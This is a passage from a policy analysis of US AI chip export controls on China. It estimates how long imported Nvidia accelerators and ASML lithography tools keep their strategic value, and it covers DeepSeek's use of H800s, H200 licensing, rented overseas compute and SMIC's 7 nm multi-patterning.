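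This is a single year's growth and may be exceptional. Part of the jump probably came from Nvidia's move to racks in which 72 chips work almost as one machine. According to figures in Epoch AI's study of Huawei and Nvidia, each chip in a Blackwell rack can send data to the others at 900 gigabytes a second, nine times as fast as it can send data outside the rack. The industry can make that change only once, although Nvidia plans to link larger groups of chips in later generations.

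Some older chips will also hold up better than others. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the ban on the A800 and H800, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor). ChinaTalk argues that it may be better than an H100 at running models for users, even though it counts as less than a sixth of an H100-equivalent. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80, so it should keep its value for agent work longer. A buyer that expected to lose its supplier would have good reason to favour memory over arithmetic speed.

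### Measured against what China has

A government worried about a race between countries would naturally compare a past sale of chips with the world's stock. That comparison is less helpful for judging how much the sale still contributes to what China can do, which depends on how quickly China's other computing power grows.

Let M be the imported batch and D everything else the buyer has when sales stop. If D grows by a factor h each year and M stays fixed, then after t years the imports make up

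M / (D × h^t + M)

of the buyer's total. The table starts with imports equal to everything else, so M = D.

| Yearly growth factor of the buyer's other supply, h | After one year | After two years | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 43% | 37% | 31% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 31% | 23% | 12% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 11% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 29% | 14% | 6% | 1% |

Estimating D for China requires counting all of its chips, including those that people have tried to hide. ChinaTalk tried to estimate each source separately, using company reports for legal sales and simulations for smuggled chips and for chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

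| Source of China's computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk separately worked backwards from the computing that China's AI models would need and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident in its estimate only to within a factor of ten.

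Smuggling is the hardest part to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. One starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered schemes. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each one sells. The estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 came from the newer and faster Blackwell generation.

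Estimates of China's share of the world's stock vary widely with what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, a falling share, but it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and reports that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China. That fits ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, or 9% of the 20 million. Including rented chips would raise the share to 14%, but they are in foreign data centres, where governments can still cut off access. Since the question is what China would keep, 1.8 million is the better value of D.

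### How tight equipment controls preserve the value of imported chips

China's supply of domestically made accelerators will probably grow far more slowly than the world's stock if the controls on equipment and memory hold. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 750,000 use slower memory. The stockpile is running out, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 with Chinese HBM alone.

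If Huawei's chips added 900,000 H100-equivalents to China's stock each year from 2026 to 2028, the stock would grow from 1.8 million to 4.5 million, or by a factor of about 1.36 a year. If smuggling also continued at 480,000 a year, Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, the factor would be about 1.5. Chips from other Chinese designers would raise it somewhat further, although those companies compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

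This scenario adds a million H200s, delivered at the end of 2025 and followed by a ban. The last row assumes that China could double its other supply every year.

| A million imported H200s as a share of | At the end of 2025 | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| The world's stock | 5% | 0.3% |
| China's chips, if Huawei adds 900,000 H100-equivalents a year | 36% | 18% |
| China's chips, if its other supply doubles every year | 36% | 6% |

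By 2028, an American official comparing the two countries' computing power could reasonably conclude that the sale no longer mattered, even though those chips would still provide nearly a fifth of the computing power in China's data centres.

The estimate of a fifth is probably too low, because rated speed overstates how much useful work Chinese chips do. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. If an H100-equivalent of Chinese-made hardware did only 70% as much useful work as an imported one, the million H200s would account for about 23% of China's effective computing power after three years instead of 18%. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to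 keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

This complicates the policy of selling China finished chips while keeping equipment controls tight. The controls hold down h, and a low h makes the imported chips hold their value for longer. Letting China buy better tools would make past chip sales matter less, but only by giving China a growing supply of its own chips. That is a much larger concession, so the effect doesn't justify selling the tools. Still, a government can't assume that chips sold under tight equipment controls will shrink as a share of their owner's computing power as quickly as they shrink as a share of the world's.

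The forecast of slow growth could easily be wrong. By ChinaTalk's figures, China's stock of foreign chips roughly quadrupled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from about 220,000 H100-equivalents to 910,000, through H20 sales and smuggling. An h of about 1.4 depends on such channels staying narrow and on China's memory makers expanding no faster than expected. Under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone. Even at the lower figure, China's total would grow at least 1.9 times a year for two years from 4.5 million at the end of 2028. A million H200s would then fall to about 6% of the total by the end of 2030.

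### Relative contests and thresholds

So far this section has measured old chips by their share of total computing power. That is the right measure when a country's success depends on having more computing power than its rivals. But some uses of AI need only a certain amount, and a fixed stock can become more useful for those over time.

Better algorithms reduce the computing that a given task requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, a fixed fleet can do a^t times as much of that task after t years. The rest of the world gets the same improvement and also has g^t times as many chips, so a^t cancels when the two are compared, and the fleet's share shrinks as fast as it would without better algorithms. If what matters is how much of the task the fleet can do, rather than its share, the full a^t gain counts.

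If the computing needed to run a model at a useful level of ability fell by two-thirds each year (a hypothetical rate), a fleet of chips that can run 1,000 copies today could run 27,000 equally able copies in three years. A fleet ten times too small for a task today could do it in about two years.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A stock of 100,000 H200s running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed could repeat that training in about five months, and could do so for as long as the chips work. But the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued for three years beyond Grok 4, a frontier training run would need 125 times as much computing and take the same chips about 50 years.

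Strong evidence shows that fixed hardware gains ability over time. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for part of that fall, so an owner of old chips gains less than those figures suggest. A cleaner test holds the hardware constant, and Epoch AI's review of 2025 reported that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less. A chip's output also depends on the software used to run models. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis measured a nearly fivefold difference in output per chip between two such programs on the same Nvidia rack.

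A buyer under export controls can share in these gains without importing anything, because many developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a model) for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best of these models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. The main physical obstacle is memory, because a new model may be too large to run well on old chips until someone produces a smaller version. However, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly catch up with today's frontier.

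Few commercial thresholds stay fixed. Customers who could do useful work with last year's model often want this year's, and they give it longer tasks. *The Epoch Brief* reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. A Chinese AI company competing for users abroad is therefore judged largely against its rivals, and its old chips will lose competitive value roughly as the dilution formula predicts.

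State security work is more likely to involve a fixed requirement. An agency that wants to transcribe and search a city's phone calls has a limited number of calls to process, and better algorithms make the job cheaper every year. The number of chips a rival buys doesn't affect how well the agency can do this work.

Cyberattacks can fall into either category. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best downloadable models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. An attacker with old accelerators and such a model can break into any system whose weaknesses the model can find. If defenders have used a newer model to find and fix those weaknesses, the attacker has to catch up with them, and the contest becomes relative. If a hospital installs its updates two years late, the attacker's old chips stay useful against it for two more years.

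Who crosses a threshold first can matter even if everyone eventually crosses it. If the computing needed for some capability falls by a factor a each year, a country whose fleet is k times too small will reach it log k / log a years after a country whose fleet is just large enough today. At the invented threefold rate, a tenfold gap in computing power means a delay of about two years. The delay could be decisive if the leader can use the time to build a defence or extend its lead, but it would matter very little if the capability is dangerous whoever has it.

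## What does China keep after sales of finished chips stop?

Washington has let Nvidia sell AI chips to China in three rounds since the first controls of October 2022, and each round has ended or dwindled. The chips that had already arrived stayed in China.

| Chips | Period of permitted sales | Estimated volume | What ended the sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 237,000 chips (155,000 H100-equivalents) | A tighter US rule |
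| H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025, and again from July 2025 | At most about 2 million chips (300,000 H100-equivalents) | A US licence requirement, then a lack of Chinese orders |
| H200 | From January 2026 | About 90,000 sold in the quarter to late October, plus a reported 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong | Nvidia, which gave no reason |

### The A800 and H800

The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS, ended sales of these two chips to China after about a year. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set 17 November 2023 as the tighter rule's effective date, but Nvidia told investors that the government had applied the rule to its chips immediately, on 23 October.

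The best-documented use of these chips came more than a year later, in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, then one of the strongest models that anyone could download. The V3 technical report describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s that spent 2.788 million chip-hours on the final training, or 57 days for the whole cluster. ChinaTalk estimates that 116,000 H800s were sold to China, so DeepSeek needed less than 2% of them.

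DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out the earlier research and trial runs, which also needed chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan conclude that DeepSeek's 2025 models probably relied on older imports, and the V3 report strengthens that conclusion. V3 was trained on H800s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China after October 2023, and it was the base for R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

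DeepSeek also used H800s to serve its customers. In a March 2025 overview of its systems, it reported running V3 and R1 on an average of about 1,800 H800s over a 24-hour period at the end of February. That was 16 months after American sales of the chip had stopped.

The Chinese military has shown interest in the resulting AI models. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) draws on a Georgetown University study of thousands of the military's procurement documents, in which DeepSeek appears repeatedly. The documents include requests for drone swarms, target recognition and systems to help commanders make decisions. Many of the requests are for small sums and short projects, so they are better evidence of what the military wants to try than of what it already has working. Bresnick also concedes that several of these uses, particularly in computer vision, don't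 need advanced chips.

### The H20

The Trump administration halted sales of the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

No public count of H20 deliveries exists, but a rough upper limit can be calculated from ChinaTalk's estimate that China legally imported 460,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting the A800s and H800s leaves 305,000. An H20 is worth about 15% of an H100, so if the remainder were all H20s, China would have received about two million of them. According to its accounts, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April 2025 and could not ship another $2.5 billion because of the new licence requirement.

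Chinese companies wanted the H20 mainly for running models. Reuters reported in February 2025 that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were sharply increasing their H20 orders to meet demand for DeepSeek's models. The first round of chip sales had therefore helped create demand for chips from the second.

After Washington lifted its halt on H20 sales, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the chips in the quarter to October 2025. It blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition for the missing orders. By then, Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the chip and urged companies to avoid it. This casts doubt on the common claim about easing chip controls, which assumes that the buyer has to keep coming back to the seller. A Chinese company might well keep buying if left to itself, but Beijing can decide that it should buy less.

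### The H200

The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20, because it has more than six times the arithmetic speed. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The new policy covers chips up to about a third faster than the H200, including AMD's MI325X. For each chip, a seller may ship China at most half the number it has shipped to customers in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated that this limit could allow up to two million H200s. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

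Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200 chips by April, but few arrived. Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then held up the imports. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

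In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its sales forecast. According to AsiaOne, Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

The US government still permitted the sales. Kessler had recently been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three people with knowledge of the matter. But Nvidia was under political pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before after scrutiny of ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips.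 Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, came closest to giving an explanation when he spoke of "national security dynamics" changing the company's market, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

How much China keeps from this round of sales depends on a stockpile in Hong Kong. AsiaOne reports that around 600,000 H200s were there in November, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a licence to export to China can cover shipments there, and Chinese rules that keep chips off the mainland don't bar them from Hong Kong.

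The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At an assumed $27,000 each, $2.4 billion in sales would cover about 89,000 chips, which roughly fits reports that several large companies received 10,000 apiece. Another 600,000 would have cost about $16 billion. Since exports were still minimal in mid-July and the quarter began later that month, Nvidia can't have booked most of those chips as sales by 25 October. Either the count is too high or Nvidia and its distributors still owned most of the chips.

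If Nvidia still owns the chips that Beijing has not yet let in, its halt probably covers them too, and China keeps about 100,000 H200s. Those would add about 4% to the 2.7 million H100-equivalents that Chinese data centres would otherwise hold at the end of 2026, assuming Huawei adds 900,000 this year to the 1.8 million they held at the end of 2025. If Chinese companies own the chips, Beijing can let them in whenever it likes, and the H200s would add about a quarter to China's computing power after sales had officially stopped.

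### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The day before Kress's announcement, the Commerce Department issued a rule targeting the computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that this amounts to about a million H100-equivalents, more than a third of all the computing power Chinese companies use. The rule did not ban H200 sales to China.

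The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers. The law firm dates the rule from 19 November, though Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that it took effect immediately. Companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to get the new licences, according to Johnson. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

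Of these arrangements, only renting lets a government take back the chips themselves. When a data-centre operator ends a contract, it keeps the hardware, and its Chinese customer loses all use of it that day. But the customer can copy whatever it has already made back to China. Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train large language models in such data centres. A later cut-off would not affect the models they had already finished.

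### What outlasts the chips

The most obvious thing China keeps is the models it has trained, but models go out of date far faster than chips wear out. The best downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a model that leads today may be overtaken by next summer.

A trained model remains useful as a starting point for later models after newer ones overtake it. DeepSeek trained V3's base model further to produce V3.1 in August 2025, then built V3.2, released that December, on top of V3.1. V3's 57-day training run on H800s was therefore still contributing to DeepSeek's main product a year after V3's release and more than two years after sales of those chips stopped.

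A model also needs chips to run on. V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used. That is too much for a server with eight 80-gigabyte H800s, but it fits on one with eight 141-gigabyte H200s. A country that lost its imported chips could keep its models and still struggle to offer them to many users.

DeepSeek published V3's weights, which limits how much the model adds to China's relative position. Anyone can download it, including the US military, and without it the Chinese military could have used a foreign model such as Meta's Llama. Because N(t) includes everything that people outside China publish, the residual advantage from a published Chinese model is only the margin by which it beats the best downloadable foreign model. For general-purpose models, that margin seldom lasts long. A model that its owner keeps secret could give China a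 larger advantage.

Research results don't wear out, but the advantage they bring ends when rivals learn them. DeepSeek published most of its methods in the V3 report. A company that keeps its results secret has an advantage until its staff move to competitors or someone else makes the same discovery. Researchers need chips to get these results because they find out what works by training many smaller models. An engineer who learns that a promising design fails will still know it after the chips are gone.

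Models also produce data for training other models. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 worked examples, then trained six smaller models on them, starting from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Such data loses most of its value once a stronger model can produce better examples, perhaps within a year. By then the smaller models have already been trained on it, and they can run on hardware that cannot run R1.

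Revenue is easier to estimate. An H100 that is busy 70% of the time earns about $12,900 a year at the December 2025 rent of $2.10 an hour. A batch of 100,000 would bring in $1.3 billion a year before running costs, so at $27,000 a chip the buyer would need more than two years to recover the price. Rents have risen since then, and a successful AI company can earn much more than rent. DeepSeek calculated that its 1,800 chips could in theory bring in $562,000 a day, compared with the $87,000 a day it would cost to rent them, but its actual income was much lower because many users paid nothing or got a discount. Money keeps its value better than anything else on this list. If controls were renewed, a Chinese company could not use it to buy Nvidia's chips, but it could buy Huawei's or hire engineers.

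Skill in running large clusters lasts as long as the people who have it stay together and keep practising. The links between DeepSeek's H800s were less than half as fast as those between H100s, so its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing cores on each chip to move data, limited how many servers each piece of text was sent to, and had the chips calculate and communicate at the same time. DeepSeek reported that training never went so wrong that it had to go back to an earlier save. A team with that experience would do well on its next Nvidia cluster. Its skill carries over less easily to other hardware, as DeepSeek found when it failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips. If China's Nvidia chips gradually failed, the part of this skill specific to Nvidia would lose its value too.

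All of these gains depend on how long the chips have been in use, and the H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong have so far produced none. But a deal that gave a Chinese company 2,000 good chips and collapsed two months later would have lasted long enough for a training run the size of V3's.

### When the decisive period is short

The evidence so far suggests that most of the benefit China keeps from imported chips fades within a few years. This should reassure American officials only if the next few years are not the critical ones.

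Suppose AI progress over the next two or three years gives either the United States or China an advantage that the other can't later undo. If 4% of chips are lost each year, the central estimate given earlier, 92% of those delivered today would still work after two years. The H200 would also still be within the period when it would usually be used to train large models, which lasts until about 2028. The chips would therefore become obsolete too late for their obsolescence to be a safeguard.

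The argument correctly shows that the chips will last long enough to affect the outcome, but whether they do depends on how many there are. The next table compares deliveries of three sizes, each made at the end of 2026 and used for two years. It assumes that, apart from these deliveries, Chinese data centres hold 2.7 million H100-equivalents and gain 900,000 a year from Huawei, while the world's stock starts at 53 million and grows 2.5-fold a year.

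| H200s delivered | Share of computing done in China over two years | Share of computing done worldwide over two years | Time saved in reaching a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3% | 0.07% | 12 days |
| 700,000 | 16% | 0.5% | 2.5 months |
| 2 million | 36% | 1.3% | 6 months |

The last column uses the earlier threshold formula, log k / log a, where k is China's stock with the delivery divided by its stock without it, and a is again the invented rate of 3. The true saving would be a little smaller because China's own stock is also growing, and smaller still if algorithms improved faster.

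The 100,000 or so H200s that probably reached mainland China would hardly affect a two-year race. Two million, roughly what the American cap might have allowed, would have supplied more than a third of the computing done in China and brought the country to a given capability about half a year sooner. Six months could be decisive if the leader is only a few months ahead, but would matter far less if the lead is several years.

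The same chips look much less important over ten years. If 700,000 H200s work for six years and Huawei's output never rises above 900,000 H100-equivalents a year, they would do about 6% of the computing in China over the decade, and less if Chinese production grows.

### Two views of the timetable

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts for advanced AI sharply earlier. All the contributors to its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

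On that timetable, an H200 delivered in the autumn of 2026 would be little more than a year old when the most important changes began. Its value to China might even have risen by then, because a chip first used to answer customers' questions could run an automated researcher if China had a good enough model, and 700,000 such chips could run a great many. Stopping sales in 2028 would be too late. Before any chips were shipped, the United States would have to decide how many it could safely let China have, because it could not count on correcting a mistake in time.

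The forecasts are a weak basis for a policy that depends on their exact dates. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which may not be typical. They have also changed a lot and could change again in either direction. Before the update, even the contributor with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that such an AI researcher would arrive before 2029. But the forecasts don't have to be probable to worry an official, because a one-in-three chance of a decisive period before 2028 is enough to make a large sale of chips a serious risk.

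In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI's effects will come more slowly. They too expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence.

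If they are right, the H200s will have dropped out of frontier training, and many will have stopped working, before AI has had most of its effect on the economy or the military. Looser export controls on finished chips would then be fairly easy to reverse, and an American negotiator should worry more about anything that raises China's chip output in the 2030s. But a Chinese manufacturer that began using AI two years earlier because it had better chips could still stay ahead of its competitors long after replacing the hardware, since on this view reorganising the company is the slow part. A slower timetable also would not protect people from uses that need only a fixed amount of computing, such as surveillance.

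The bargain between the United States and China could itself slow AI development, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows it by much. If the two governments held back their most advanced training for five years, chips delivered at the start would be old when the restraint ended. But if the agreement broke down in its first year, China would have nearly new chips as the race resumed.

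## How long do chipmaking tools stay useful, and what can old ones make?

Accelerators lose strategic value mainly because newer chips overtake them. Lithography machines can become obsolete the same way, but much more slowly. Chinese fabs now make 7 nm chips on machines sold for making older generations of chips.

### Machines that work for decades

About 95% of the lithography machines that ASML sold over 30 years are still in use, according to *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023), an article on the company's website. More than 5,000 were in use at the end of 2022. The percentage includes machines that were only a few years old, so it is weaker evidence of long life than it looks.

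The PAS 5500, which ASML launched in 1991, is a better test. Powers gives the same survival rate for it, with about 1,800 machines still working. *Three decades of PAS 5500* (Hofman, 2021) reports that ASML has built every new PAS 5500 since 2009 around the core of a used one, so the youngest cores must have been about 14 years old by 2023. A loss of 5% over 14 years is less than 0.4% a year. The operators of the Delta supercomputer replaced their A100s at about the same rate, so physical wear explains little of the difference between tools and chips. The comparison somewhat favors the machines, because ASML counts a PAS 5500 as surviving even if only its core is still in use inside a rebuilt one.

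ASML can restore worn machines, which nobody can do for a dead AI accelerator. It takes each machine apart into modules, cleans and repairs the modules, and sells the reassembled machine with a new warranty. It refurbishes about 30 machines a year, mostly PAS models. ASML says its refurbished range now includes early NXT machines, and it promises to support the PAS 5500 "through 2035 and beyond". The NXT family matters more for export policy because it includes the immersion machines that Chinese fabs use for advanced chips.

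A lithography machine can stay in use for decades by moving to less demanding work. Hofman follows one PAS 5500 that the American memory maker Micron bought in the mid-1990s to print the most demanding layers of its newest chips, which had 350 nm features. As newer machines arrived, Micron moved this model to easier layers. After the industry switched to larger wafers in 2000, Micron began selling its older equipment, and another chipmaker eventually bought the machine. ASML later refurbished it and improved its resolution to 280 nm, and it went to a company that makes chips for virtual reality. Leading-edge chipmakers typically use a new lithography machine for 10 to 15 years before selling it, but it spends only part of that time on the hardest layers. That period is probably still longer than the median of 3.9 years that a modern AI chip design lasts in frontier training.

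All these figures come from a company that sells, services and refurbishes the machines, and they cover only lithography. Etching machines may well wear out faster, because their chambers are exposed to reactive gases and plasma. Depreciation schedules are as poor a guide to useful life for tools as they are for accelerators. TSMC, for example, has fully depreciated fabs that are still busy.

### How an older machine makes 7 nm chips

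A 7 nm chip does not contain lines 7 nm apart. The measurement that matters is the pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The smallest pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

pitch = 2 × k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25. Immersion machines use 193 nm light and have an NA of up to 1.35, which gives a theoretical minimum of about 71 nm. The usual EUV machine uses 13.5 nm light and has an NA of 0.33, which gives about 20 nm.

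SMIC prints much finer patterns than 71 nm without EUV. SemiAnalysis cut open a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's third-generation 7 nm process, N+3, and measured its parts under an electron microscope. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, report that the finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm. The chip's fins, the thin upright strips of silicon that carry current through each transistor, have a pitch of about 32 nm. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes the fins by self-aligned quadruple patterning, which works like this:

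1. The lithography machine prints a row of parallel ridges with a pitch of 128 nm.
2. A deposition machine coats the ridges with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on both sides of every ridge.
4. The fab removes the ridges. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so the pitch is now 64 nm.
5. The fab treats these walls as new ridges and repeats steps 2 to 4, which brings the pitch down to 32 nm.
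6. It etches the pattern into the silicon and uses further exposures to cut away the parts of lines that the design doesn't need.

Only the first step and the cuts use the lithography machine. Deposition and etching multiply the lines, so easier access to lithography machines alone would do little for a fab that could not also get good deposition and etching machines.

Less crowded layers need less of this treatment. Two of the Kirin's wiring layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which a fab can reach by halving the pitch once. Higher up, the wires are 80 nm or more apart, so one exposure is enough. When a pattern is more complicated than a row of lines, a fab can also split it between two or more exposures, each filling gaps left by the one before.

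Each extra exposure takes machine time. A modern 7 nm chip requires more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute. About a dozen layers are critical, and an immersion machine must expose each of them two to four times, while an EUV machine would need one pass. The institute estimates that Chinese fabs therefore spend one and a half to two times as many immersion-machine hours on a wafer as TSMC spends with EUV.

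Extra exposures also bring alignment errors. ASML's current flagship immersion machine can place one layer over another to within 2.5 nm, and older machines are less accurate. A 2.5 nm error is 3% of an 80 nm pitch but 8% of a 32.5 nm pitch, which is enough to make a cut in the wrong place or leave a wire poorly connected.

Small losses add up quickly over many exposures. Suppose a chip has 12 critical layers and each exposure of a critical layer ruins 2% of the chips (an invented rate).

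| Exposures of each critical layer | Total critical exposures | Chips that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 78% |
| 2 | 24 | 62% |
| 3 | 36 | 48% |
| 4 | 48 | 38% |

A fab would not expose all 12 layers four times, and its losses per exposure would fall with practice. But the table shows why chipmakers with access to EUV prefer it for their finest layers, even though a machine can cost up to $400 million.

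### What China bought

SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips in 2022, the year the US controls began. The Netherlands had blocked exports of EUV machines since 2019 but still allowed sales of immersion machines. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reportedly agreed informally to restrict more lithography equipment. The Dutch restricted exports of some DUV models that year and widened the rules in September 2024. The American Enterprise Institute calls the interval a two-year window for stockpiling.

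CNAS reports that Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest American and allied toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Their total spending on wafer-processing equipment reached a record $49.5 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, which cites the industry association SEMI.

ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute uses CNAS's estimate that 70% went to Chinese buyers to calculate that China received about 90, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Most were from the NXT:1980 series, which can process around 300 wafers an hour. The institute estimates that China has several hundred machines in total. Not all of them make AI chips or similarly advanced ones. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion,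 and other buyers make older chips for cars and appliances.

China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and about 20% in 2026. Much of this fall reflects ASML's growth elsewhere. ASML expects total revenue of €43 billion to €45 billion in 2026, and 20% of that would be about €9 billion. Its sales to China were nearly $12 billion in the record year of 2024. Chinese buyers are adding tools more slowly than before, but they are still adding them.

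### What SMIC has made with the machines

Huawei was one of TSMC's first customers for 5 nm chips, but US controls ended that supply in late 2020. It returned in late 2023 with the Kirin 9000s, made on SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process, and later moved to SMIC's N+3 process with the Kirin 9030. In October 2026 Huawei said it had shipped more than 100 million products with its own Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). If Huawei's own figure is even roughly right, SMIC's 7 nm production is more than a demonstration.

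SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. But N6 is several generations old, and density is only one measure of a process. Huawei's Kirin 9030, made on N+3, performs about as well as leading Android phone chips from three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20% more work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing one watt instead of 4.5. Huawei's designs and SMIC's manufacturing both contribute to that gap.

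Calling N+3 a 5 nm process is therefore generous. TechInsights, which takes chips apart for paying clients, found it "substantially less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes and expected significant yield problems, as quoted by 3DTested. The American Enterprise Institute wrote in 2026 that SMIC was still developing its 5 nm process. Huawei has since released a newer phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, but *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, attributes the improvement to a new method of stacking circuits.

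The record for AI accelerators is weaker than for phone chips. Huawei reportedly shipped roughly 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, most of them using silicon it had stockpiled from TSMC. As that stock runs out, Huawei has to rely on Chinese fabs, and its 2026 target is 1.6 million accelerator dies. The existing machines can almost certainly print that many, according to the American Enterprise Institute. But success with the Kirin phone processor does not guarantee good yields on the Ascend, which is much larger, so each defect wastes more silicon.

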